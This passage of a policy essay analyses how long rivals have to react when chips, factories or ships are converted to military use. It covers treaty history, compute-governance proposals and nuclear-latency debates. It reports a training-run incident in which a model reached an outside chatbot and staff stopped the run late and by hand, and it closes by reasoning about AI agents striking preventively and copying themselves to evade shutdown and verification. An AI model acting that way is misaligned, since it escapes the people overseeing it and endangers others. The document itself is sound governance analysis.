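| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last two columns come from a game with three outcomes for each country. Cooperation is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, cheating that the other side doesn't answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. A cheat who gets caught with probability p can expect 3.2 − 2.2p, so cheating is no longer worth more than cooperation once p reaches about 32%. As the catch-up time gets shorter, inspectors have to detect cheating faster to keep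 p that high, and each country has to pay for the faster inspections.

By month 24, monitoring costs so much that cooperation is worth 0.70, less than the open race. Cooperating and racing are worth the same 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. Until then, the two countries can sustain the agreement voluntarily, but the model does not predict that they will, because racing also remains a stable outcome.

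Deterrence in this game also provides only weak safety. With monitoring at the minimum level, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of not being caught in time. Governments that insisted on a better chance of catching it would need more monitoring, and the agreement would stop being worthwhile sooner.

Gan acknowledges how much of this is assumed. The six-month lead and the initial 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan chose the growth of computing power, the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring. Halving the monitoring cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance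 by the leader, although growing computing power might shorten that time too.

A less obvious assumption is that the leader loses something decisive once the follower catches up. In Gan's calculation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the final level first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. Being overtaken for a while is a disaster only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example in an attack, and the model does not establish that it could.

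The date of 18.9 months therefore deserves little weight. The prediction that catch-up time will fall is much better founded, because it assumes only that the follower's own research gets faster with more computing power. A treaty designed to detect cheating within ten months would be adequate on the first day, when catching up takes 12 months, but too slow a year later, when it takes 8.61 months. GAO worried that conversion times might change during a long agreement, and in Gan's model the time is certain to fall as long as the chips keep arriving.

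### Whether others can respond faster too

The main example assumes that a country can restart its programme immediately after discovering the cheating. If restarting takes one month, the agreement lasts until month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it takes two months, until month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months, and each month saved adds about as much back, so it matters whether AI also speeds up the defenders.

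Reactions inside a single company are already very fast. OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November 2026, keeps a register of every research job that uses the company's models. Before a model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that a job's output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop it. If Control Room fails, no research job can get output from a model. OpenAI also uses other layers of protection and, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), trains its frontier models without live internet access.

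The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring program gives the order. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes an incident in September, before Control Room's launch, in which a model in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI had expected did not happen. Staff were unsure whether to end the run, which a faster switch would not have resolved, and they stopped it by hand two and a half hours later.

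OpenAI had already tried to limit this kind of hesitation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule from August for likely breaches of critical security boundaries, under which staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The September incident shows that people do not always follow such a rule, but it at least limits how long they are supposed to debate an alert.

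Governments have nothing comparable, as the three years of diplomacy before the first Security Council resolution on Iran showed. Diplomats had to agree on what had happened and what to do, then persuade others, and faster computers shorten only some of this. Suppose others need three months to notice the 12-month conversion and eight months to respond, six to reach agreement and two for technical work. Once they notice, they have nine months left, which is just enough. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up first the owner and then the others.

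| What AI speeds up | Conversion | Detection | Warning | Reaction | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 8 months | yes |
| The owner's design and software, twentyfold | 7.25 months | 3 months | 4.25 months | 8 months | no |
| The same, and detection twofold | 7.25 months | 1.5 months | 5.75 months | 8 months | no |
| The same, and others' technical work twentyfold | 7.25 months | 1.5 months | 5.75 months | 6.1 months | no, by about ten days |

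After these improvements, negotiation takes up nearly all of the reaction time. Shortening it from six months to five would make the warning timely again, while speeding up the technical work further could save at most three days.

The comparison with OpenAI is also unequal because the company runs the chips and can therefore stop a job in 35 seconds, while a government that sees a rival start a training run has no direct way to stop it. The fast stop does help in one of the cases that looked hopeless earlier, a cyberattack that takes only minutes to prepare, but only if the attackers are renting their AI agents from a company that wants to stop them. It doesn't help against a state that has its own data centre and its own copy of the model.

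Rivals could give each other such a switch, or agree that certain runs stop automatically when an alarm sounds. But if false alarms are as common as in the earlier example, most automatic stops would interrupt harmless work. OpenAI can accept such pauses because it bears the expense itself and can restart the job when it likes. A government would be letting a rival interrupt its hospitals' and banks' computing in response to alarms that are usually false, so it would probably agree only if each stop were short and easy to reverse.

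## Rules and designs that keep conversion slow

When others cannot respond faster, they can try to slow the conversion. In the last example they were about ten days too late, so a rule that added two weeks to the owner's work would have let them respond in time. Naval powers tried such a rule a century ago. They allowed merchant ships but banned the preparations that would let an owner quickly turn one into a warship.

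### Article XIV and Japan's convertible ships

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It capped their battleships and aircraft carriers. Any of them could have undermined the caps by preparing its merchant fleet for war, so Article XIV banned preparing merchant ships in peacetime for the installation of weapons, except by stiffening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches (H.M. Stationery Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924). A liner could still become a lightly armed cruiser at short notice, but the treaty allowed no peacetime preparation for a larger conversion.

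The Washington treaty allowed Japan 81,000 tons of carriers, against 135,000 each for the United States and the British Empire. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limit to carriers under 10,000 tons, which the earlier treaty had left out. The Japanese navy responded by ordering support ships that it could later convert to carriers. It laid down *Taigei*, a submarine tender (a ship that supplies submarines), in 1933, and two more submarine tenders and two seaplane tenders by the end of 1936. As carriers, these five ships displaced about 61,000 tons, three quarters of Japan's allowance.

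The tenders did not break Article XIV, which covered only merchant ships. The Washington treaty also exempted fleet support ships from its size limit for smaller warships. It counted ships in their current form, even if they could later be converted.

Both treaties ended on 31 December 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave the first. Two years later, Japan's navy agreed to pay 60% of the cost of two fast passenger liners. In return, the shipping company accepted a double hull, a stronger main deck, more height between decks, and a layout that left room for hangars and aircraft lifts. Article XIV would probably have banned much of this had it still applied.

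| Original ship | Carrier | Treaty limits when building began | Time to convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine tender *Taigei* | *Ryūhō* | Washington and London | just over 11 months, December 1941 to November 1942 |
| Submarine tender *Tsurugizaki* | *Shōhō* (Zuihō class) | Washington and London | about a year, early 1941 to early 1942 |
| Liner *Kashiwara Maru*, unfinished | *Jun'yō* | none | 15 months from the navy's purchase |
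| Liner *Izumo Maru*, unfinished | *Hiyō* | none | nearly 18 months from the purchase |

The Japanese navy had planned to convert *Taigei* in three months. Her diesel engines had never produced more than about half the expected power, so the shipyard replaced them with steam turbines. She was already a month late when an American bomber hit her in April 1942. The navy decided to convert two seaplane tenders after losing four carriers at Midway in June 1942, but neither was ready until about November 1943.

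A rival who believed the navy's plan would have expected *Ryūhō* eight months too early. The preparations still saved time. *Jun'yō* took 37 months from the start of building to entering service, so a similar ship started on the day the navy bought *Jun'yō* would have entered service almost two years later than she did. The preparations added less fighting power, because *Ryūhō* was small, slow and weakly built, and spent most of the war ferrying aircraft and training pilots.

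The Washington treaty was much stricter about battleships that their owners had to give up. Within six months the owners had to remove the guns, the moving parts of the turrets and the aiming equipment, along with either the engines or the side armour and conning tower. Within 18 months they had to sink the ship, break it up or make it a target. The London treaty let Japan keep one such battleship, *Hiei*, for training, after removing some of her guns, armour and boilers. Japan began rebuilding her as the treaties ended and finished about three years later, in January 1940, although much of that time went into modernising her. Stripping a ship seems to have caused a much longer delay than leaving a tender unconverted.

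### Airliners as bombers

Delegates to the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 faced a much shorter conversion. Their Air Commission first tried to identify which aircraft were offensive, but in May it resolved that all air armaments could be used for offence to some extent, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932). Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had barred from having an air force, proposed classing all military aviation as offensive and abolishing or internationalising it. The commission rejected the motion by 22 votes to seven.

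A country that gave up its bombers would also have to worry about its neighbour's airliners. The French delegation argued that placing weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. Under its plan, set out in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), governments would forbid nationally held civil aircraft above a certain size, and international bodies would own all the larger transport aircraft. Companies under these bodies would fly the routes with pilots from all the member countries, and the League could requisition the whole fleet.

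The size limit was hard to set from the start. The French left the figure blank and acknowledged in a footnote that they might have to limit engine power as well as weight. Airliners and bombers both have to carry heavy loads a long way, so any limit low enough to rule out bombers would also have ruled out useful airliners.

International ownership would have left the aircraft as they were. A government that wanted bombers would first have had to seize them, and nobody could have mistaken that for ordinary business. But the airfields would have stayed under national control, so a government could have seized the aircraft there within hours. The plan would have made conversion easier to recognise but not much slower.

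In July 1932 the conference agreed in principle to abolish bombing from the air, provided that governments first agreed on limits for military aircraft and controls on civil ones. *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (de Madariaga, 1932) states that by October there was still no agreement on which weapons were offensive. A subcommittee had drafted rules on civil aircraft, their crews, subsidies and publicity, but had not reached supervision or the international regime, on which the ban depended.

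The plan failed partly because its parts depended on each other. Governments would not give up bombers until someone controlled the airliners, and countries with growing airlines had little reason to hand them over while others kept bombers. Britain also wanted to keep using bombers to police remote parts of its empire. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks faded out the next year without a treaty. Germany's new air force then used a military version of the Junkers Ju 52 airliner as a makeshift bomber. The French had been right that an airliner could carry bombs, but the Ju 52 did it poorly, and purpose-built bombers later replaced it.

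### Later treaties that did better

Later agreements had more success with things that inspectors could count or see leaving a building. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collect several examples to support a draft treaty on AI. One is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, each side could keep inspectors at the gate of a former missile plant. The inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant.

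Gate inspections suit missiles because a missile has to leave the factory in a large vehicle, but they would do little to contain a finished AI model. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the leading openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a playing card.

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to setting a rule about conversion time. States have declared 97 production plants under it and destroyed most of them under inspection. A state could also convert a plant to civilian work, but only if converting it back would be no easier than converting any other civilian plant to weapons production. This test is better than Article XIV's because it covers anything that would make the plant quick to convert, without needing a list of forbidden preparations.

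The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited each of the two alliances to 20,000 tanks in the treaty area, with no more than 16,500 in active units. The rest had to be stored at declared sites open to inspection. Storage alone caused little delay, since a tank in good order can drive out on the day its crew arrives. But moving thousands of tanks out of their depots would have been visible and hard to explain as routine. Russia stopped taking part in 2007, which ended the inspections on its territory.

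### Limiting the links between chips

The nearest equivalent of Article XIV for AI chips would let owners keep their chips but not connect them into a large training cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed fast links within approved groups of chips and very slow links to everything else, exempting consumer devices.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates how slow the links would have to be, using the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in groups of 128 GPUs. During training, each group had to send out about 810 gigabytes of corrections to the model every 6.2 seconds and receive the same amount back. If the same group were answering text requests instead, it would take in about 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits each.

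| Work | Data in or out of each group of 128 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Training that exchanges corrections 100 times less often and compresses them 100-fold | 13.1 MB/s |
| Text inference | 85 kB/s |
| Proposed cap | 125 kB/s |

The cap is an eighth of the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed after testing network traffic. Even with both ways of saving data, training would need about 105 times the permitted rate, so it would run about 100 times slower.

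Suppose an owner has 10,000 H100s, which make 78 such groups. If training across all 78 were slowed a hundredfold, it would be slower than training on one group alone, so the owner would do better to use a single group. That group would need about two years for a pretraining run like Beam's, which the 10,000 H100s could finish in ten days without the cap.

People using AI for text would hardly notice the cap, but images, audio and video might exceed it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that operators might have to block these. Loading the Llama model through a capped link would take 75 days, so inspectors would again have to allow occasional bursts above the cap, perhaps once every 48 hours. They would also have to look for hidden radio links, since one as fast as a 5G phone's could defeat the cap.

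The two-year delay applies only to an owner who cheats in secret. A government that openly left the agreement could reinstall the old network equipment. If that took three weeks, it could finish the ten-day run about a month after leaving. Manufacturers could instead build the limit into the chips, so that breaking out would require new chips, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take three to five years to develop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists problems that engineers would have to solve first, such as how to replace a broken chip in a fixed group without giving the owner a way to add others.

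Better training methods are the main threat to a bandwidth cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the cap's long-term value "increasingly questionable" because researchers at Google DeepMind had cut the bandwidth that training needs about a hundredfold. That result alone would not defeat the proposed cap, which already assumes a 10,000-fold saving. But with a 10,000-fold saving, training moves only about 150 times as much data as text inference, and another hundredfold saving would make the two hard to tell apart by bandwidth.

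### Small clusters and specialised chips

The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to move them to declared data centres open to inspectors, and could keep using them remotely.

Scher and colleagues chose their threshold of 16 H100s partly for the delay it creates. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what Beam's pretraining needed. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform that many operations, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Other proposals are far more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, and the four that gave figures set training limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two of those four would start regulating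 clusters at the equivalent of about 100 and 1,000 H100s, respectively.

The two years would shrink as training methods improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 16 H100s two years to train today would take them eight months a year from now and less than three months a year after that. At the fastest rate, it would take them 12 days a year from now. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which burdens ordinary researchers much more than the limit on chips does.

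An owner might also train one model on many small clusters over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The draft treats clusters that work together as one, so this would be illegal, but inspectors might not find out. Memory is a further obstacle, because sixteen H100s together hold about 1.3 terabytes, enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters in the standard way, or roughly a sixth of Beam's size. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for the data transfers such a run would produce.

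Neither rule delays a cyberattack much. Sixteen H100s have more than twice the memory needed to run Beam. The thousand agents in the earlier cyberattack example would fit on two to twenty permitted clusters.

Chips that can only do inference, or only run one model, have the same weakness if the model is good enough for the attack. They do delay training until the owner can get general chips, which might take three months for a company that can buy them freely and much longer for one under an embargo. For a state with its own chip factories, the wait depends on what else those factories can make. These chips also give ordinary users less flexibility. A hospital with inference-only chips, for example, could not train a model on its own records.

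### Switching the chips off

The MIRI draft would require owners to power down their chips if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, and to let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Unlike the other rules, this would delay a cyberattack as well as training, provided the owner had no other chips. Barnett regards it as a last resort because everyone would lose the benefits of the AI systems that ran on those chips.

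Switching off a data centre would delay conversion only briefly. The owner could restore power and load a model within hours, so others would have almost no warning if the inspectors had to leave. The naval treaty of 1922 required countries to remove the guns from battleships they took out of service, rather than just keep the ships in port. The equivalent for a data centre would be to remove the network switches or power supplies and store them in another country. The owner would then have to recover the parts or buy new ones, which could take weeks or, for large transformers, more than a year.

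| Rule | End point it delays | Estimated delay | How an owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between groups of 128 chips | training | about 100 times slower, or two years for a run like Beam's | refit the network, probably in weeks |
| Inference-only or single-model chips | training | the wait for general chips, from about three months | only by getting other chips |
| Unmonitored clusters of at most 16 H100s | training | two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and falling | connect the clusters |
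| Chips powered down | cyberattack and training | hours | restore the power |
| Chips and chip factories scrapped | cyberattack and training | a decade or more | rebuild the industry |

None of these rules directly delays the mass production of weapons, which depends on factories.

### Keeping the chips or destroying them

The MIRI draft leaves large data centres intact, under inspection, and allows them to run existing models. A government that expelled the inspectors would therefore still have all its chips and could start a banned training run the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave others too little time to respond. If governments scrapped the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. That is by far the longest delay in the table, but scrapping them would also end nearly all the AI services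 people now use.

The draft agreement allows the chips to be kept, on the expectation that good inspection and a firm response will be enough. To shorten the response time, it would gather chips at known sites, where others could disable them more easily. It would also let the United States and China, which would jointly run the agreement, cap the number of chips made each year. Without a cap, a country could stockpile chips lawfully, then leave the agreement needing much less time to build a more capable model than it did when it joined.

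The draft also relies on stopping training before anyone creates a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, its owner needs only a few chips to run it, and limits on training no longer help. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI research much by themselves. OpenAI's agents have since become much better at research tasks. Barnett thinks creating a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, because no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

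## Whether a long conversion time reassures rivals

If rules like these kept anyone from turning chips or factories into a means of attack in less than eight months, rivals would have more time to respond. But they would know no more than before about what the owner intends.

In Jervis's account, peaceful states could reassure rivals by buying defensive weapons. But a conversion time set by the technology is the same whether the owner is peaceful or plans to attack, so it should not change how much rivals suspect the owner. The delay helps a rival only if the rival has a response ready.

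A neighbour that faces a convertible factory has to watch it and stay ready to respond for as long as the factory exists. Other states have no reason to worry if the neighbour only prepares to patch its networks or build shelters. But if it prepares to convert its own factories, its preparations look like the ones it fears, and the security dilemma returns as states compete to be readier to convert.

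An owner can still reveal something about its intentions by accepting a longer delay than it has to. If, for example, six in ten peaceful owners but only one in ten attackers would agree to store their data centre's spare power supplies abroad, an observer who thinks there is a 10% chance that an owner is an attacker should lower that to about 2% if the owner agrees. These figures are invented, and the argument is an inference from Jervis's reasoning about purchases. The observer would learn nothing if every owner had to do this, because the reassurance comes from the owner's choice.

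### Deterrence without weapons

The fullest case for relying on delay comes from debates about nuclear disarmament. Countries that scrapped their bombs would still know how to build them, and some writers saw this as an advantage. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) traces the idea to the American plan of 1946. The planned international authority could not have defended its plants against the host governments. The planners therefore wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize those on theirs and catch up.

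The writer Jonathan Schell developed this into "weaponless deterrence" in *The Abolition* (1984). Countries would abolish nuclear weapons but keep agreed preparations for making them. A government that cheated would gain no lasting advantage, because the others would rearm too. As Schell put it, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". He also wanted countries to keep well-tested defences, which a small and untested secret force would struggle to get through.

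In *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and a book he edited two years later, Mazarr proposed a version with a much shorter delay. Countries would keep warheads, missiles and guidance sets apart, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had in mind hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months.

These proposals disagree about how long the delay should be because one figure has to cover both a country that cheats and the countries that respond. Everyone wants to slow the cheat without slowing the response, but if all of them have similar factories, a longer delay for the cheat also postpones the retaliation that is supposed to deter it.

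The United States already relies to some extent on its ability to build more weapons. Its 2010 nuclear policy review said that better factories would let the country keep fewer spare warheads. But the country also kept many weapons ready for use, so its experience does not show whether factories alone can deter an attack.

### When the ability to build a bomb helps

Better evidence comes from countries with nuclear latency, meaning they could build a bomb but have not. Lodgaard summarises the counts in *Influence Without Arms*, political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's book covering 1939 to 2012. Thirteen countries got as far as making bomb material in laboratory quantities, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten built weapons.

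Fuhrmann describes several ways a latent country can deter others. It can threaten to build a bomb if provoked, threaten to build one and retaliate later, or leave others unsure whether it already has one. In a talk at UCLA, he presented evidence that some leaders believe such deterrence works. Ford gives an example involving an ally. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance. Japan's foreign minister then said that his country did not need nuclear weapons.

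The results depend heavily on what else the country does. According to NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of another of Fuhrmann's talks, adversaries are more likely to adopt favourable policies towards latent states with restrained programmes. States that actively pursue weapons often face entrenched opposition, regional instability and the risk of preventive strikes. Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that latency has some use but cannot fully replace assembled weapons.

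Two countries with the same conversion time can get opposite reactions, because restraint gives others some evidence about intent that the delay alone does not provide. But it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from latency. Restrained countries such as Japan and Germany are also rich and have powerful allies, so their neighbours might have treated them well anyway.

### Schelling's objection

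In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) thought a disarmed world could be more dangerous than one with some nuclear weapons. He compared a latent nuclear power to Switzerland, which does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. To know how dangerous such a country is, others need a schedule of how many weapons it could have by what date. Schelling expected a dozen or more countries to keep such schedules, along with plans for attacking one another's nuclear plants.

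In a serious crisis, each government would expect the others to rearm and would hurry to do the same. The first to finish could bomb its enemy's unfinished plants, demand that the enemy let saboteurs in to find them, or strike the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. That government would see any of these as self-defence. Schelling mentioned one peaceful alternative, an emergency agreement for all sides to build small arsenals under inspection, but he had little confidence in it.

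The political scientist Charles Glaser made a related criticism, known as the instability of small numbers. Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, explains that Glaser and Schelling both feared that the winner of a rearmament race would use its weapons because it had less reason to fear retaliation. Ten hidden weapons could decide a war if nobody else had any, though they change little when each side has thousands.

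Europe in 1914 is the usual example of how slow, visible preparation can make a rival more dangerous. Mobilising an army took weeks and everyone could see it, so governments had notice under the warning formula. But Russia mobilised more slowly than Germany, and Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready. Russia's long preparation time therefore gave Germany a reason to attack early, though historians disagree about how much the timetables drove the decisions.

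Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, worried instead that an aggressor might seize a city such as Hamburg while its victim was still months from having a bomb. By the time the victim had rearmed, starting a nuclear war to recover one city would seem absurd. Even if nobody races to rearm, the delay is harmful because it makes retaliation late.

### The replies

Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that countries would plan to launch their weapons as they reassembled them. Ford answers that they would still be tempted to, whatever their official plans. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, expected forces rebuilt early in a crisis to stabilize its later stages. Ford points out that if ready weapons stabilize a crisis, that is a reason not to give them up.

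Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, disputes Schelling's premise that a handful of bombs would decide a war, because destroying cities has rarely won one. In the American Civil War, Atlanta burned and Richmond fell, but the fighting ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. Bollfrass also argues that countries willing to disarm would already have improved their relations and prepared to punish violators with conventional forces.

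That may be true of nuclear disarmament, but it is a weak reply for chips and factories, because rivals already own these without having settled anything. Conventional enforcement also has limits. In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, Schell conceded that if Russia broke such an agreement, others could do nothing to stop it except rearm. Even rearmament might not come promptly. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND researchers, doubted that an American president would restart weapons production except against an extraordinary threat, because many other countries might then follow.

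The British official Michael Quinlan objected that weaponless deterrence requires "worldwide and long-sighted wisdom". Sagan's defence is more modest. He replies that a world with many nuclear arsenals requires at least as much wisdom, and that mistakes there would do more damage. He also credits Glaser with the argument that governments without nuclear weapons would take violations more seriously, because they could not rely on deterrence to contain a new nuclear state. This is a good reason to prefer potential weapons to real ones, but it does not make a long conversion time as reassuring to rivals as a fort.

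### A race between two parties

*Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers* (Reppy and Kelleher, 2017) discusses the physicist James Acton's narrow definition of stability, under which a situation is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. The same idea applies to starting a conversion.

Suppose A and B each need eight months to convert. A starts, and B notices after two months and immediately starts too. A finishes in month 8 and B in month 10, so A has a two-month head start.

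Head start = detection time + B's conversion time − A's conversion time

When both sides take equally long to convert, the length of the conversion doesn't change A's head start. If both needed two years instead of eight months, diplomats would have longer to work, but A's head start would still be two months. Whether that head start is decisive depends on how quickly A could use its new capability to wreck B's unfinished conversion. All times in the table are in months.

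| A's conversion | B's conversion | B notices after | A's head start | Time A needs to disable B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | neither side gains |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A disables B |
| 24 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A disables B |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | B finishes in time |
| 8 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 | A disables B |

Fear can start the race even if neither side wants to win it. Suppose each side values the outcome at 3 if both hold back and at 1 if both end up armed. A side that starts alone and disables the other gets 2.5, and the disabled side gets 0. Both sides therefore prefer peace to victory. If v is the chance that a head start disables the late side, and q is the chance that the other side is about to start, then starting is the better choice when

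q > (2 − 1.5v) / (2 − 0.5v)

| Chance that a head start disables the late side | Suspicion at which a peaceful party starts |
|---|---|
| 0% | never |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 75% | 54% |
| 100% | 33% |

A peaceful party has no reason to start first, however suspicious it is, if the late side can always finish in time. But if the late side is certain to lose, a suspicion of one in three is enough reason to start first. Each side also knows that the other can do this calculation, which is a reason to be more suspicious.

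Protecting the capacity to convert is therefore as important as making conversion slow. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz thought countries could bury and disperse the necessary equipment. Ford considers this much harder than hiding a missile submarine, because factories, material stores, delivery vehicles and communications would all have to survive. An attacker would need to disable only one of these. Schelling made the same objection to storing warheads away from their missiles, since an enemy could then hit the warhead, the missile or the road between them.

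The protection that calms a race also makes a cheat harder to stop. Gathering chips at known sites, as the MIRI draft treaty proposes, makes a cheat easier to stop but also makes a law-abiding owner easier to attack. Defences can likewise protect the side that starts late while it catches up, but a cheat can also use them to weaken an attack by the small force that side eventually builds.

### Attacking before the conversion is complete

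B could also attack A while A is still converting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so destructive that both sides should prefer a peaceful settlement. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, sees the same problem in nuclear disarmament, because nuclear states cannot reliably commit not to rearm during a conflict.

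Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why large, rapid shifts in power are dangerous. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. B has a 60% chance of winning a war today, so it can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting. Once A has finished converting, B's chance falls to 20%. A could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would leave B no more than 30. A can promise B 50 today, but it will have no reason to keep that promise after converting, so B does better by attacking now.

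In this example, attacking early pays if

fall in B's chance of winning × value at stake > combined cost of war

Here the left side is 40 and the right side is 20. The calculation assumes that most of the benefits lie in the future, so A cannot compensate B before the shift. The result depends on how vulnerable A is while it converts. If A's plants are exposed and an attack would cost each side only 3, B attacks if the fall exceeds six percentage points. If the plants are deep underground and a war would cost each side 25, B attacks only if the fall exceeds 50 points.

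The speed of the shift also matters, because a gradual shift gives the two sides time to adjust their bargain. A drone factory that raises output a little each month therefore seems less provocative than a capability that is useless until it is complete. An AI model that suddenly passes a test of attack skills would be closer to the second case.

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either was operating. When Iran was bombed in June 2025, it was still some months from a bomb by American estimates. Such attacks are not inevitable, since nobody bombed the programmes of the ten countries that went on to build nuclear weapons.

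In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that a state usually becomes stronger because it chose to invest in doing so. If its rival would notice and attack, the state does better not to invest, and there is no war. If the expected gain in power is too small to justify a preventive attack, the state can invest, and again there is no war. War becomes a danger when the gain would be large and the rival cannot reliably observe the investment. The state may then risk investing in secret, or the rival may attack a state that is not investing. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified partly by citing a nuclear weapons programme that no longer existed.

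Governments are especially likely to make this kind of mistake about chips and factories. If one alarm in twelve is genuine, as in the earlier example, a government that attacked after every alarm would hit eleven innocent owners for each guilty one. A long conversion time helps because a government with six months' warning can investigate for three and still have three left to act. This works only if the site stays within reach. If the owner could move its equipment underground in the first month, the government would have a reason to strike before it knew the facts.

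### AI agents with limited goals

All these writers wrote about states, so applying their arguments to AI agents is an inference. Suppose two agents each control data centres and factories, and each wants only to keep a fixed set of projects running. Both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. An agent with no use for its rival's resources might value winning at 1.5 instead of 2.5. If a head start were certain to be decisive, it would start once its suspicion reached 60% instead of 33%. Limited goals reduce the pressure to race but do not remove it, because the agent can still lose everything it cares about. Its rival also cannot directly see that its goals are limited.

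The assumption that industry is slow and visible also holds for an agent that needs physical weapons, because it would still have to order tools, wait for transformers and test what it built. The assumption fails for cyberattacks, whether by agents or by states.

Diplomacy over Iran took years, while an agent might respond to an alarm within seconds. If both sides needed eight months to convert a factory and one started an hour after the other, the delay would be unlikely to matter. A contest over factories might therefore be more stable between two fast agents than between two governments, but in a contest over software, an hour could be long enough for one side to disable the other.

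An agent may also risk less than a state does by attacking preventively. States risk soldiers, trade and alliances, which keeps the right side of the inequality high. If an agent could shut down a rival's data centre by hacking it, and each side's losses from the fight were only 1, a fall of just over two percentage points in the agent's chance of winning would justify an attack. People could increase an attacker's losses by cutting off its electricity, as long as they controlled the supply and were willing to do so.

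Unlike a state, an agent can copy itself, so it could survive the loss of any one site by keeping copies elsewhere. That would make striking first less tempting. But a copy on a drive cannot respond until it has chips and power, so an attacker might still win by destroying those. Copies also make agreements harder to check, because a rival could watch an agent shut down at one site without knowing whether it was running at another.

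Agents might coordinate better than governments do. They could split a large change in power into hundreds of steps, each too small to justify an attack. Each side would take its next step only after the other had matched the last one. For factories, someone would still have to check each physical step, so the process could go no faster than the inspections.

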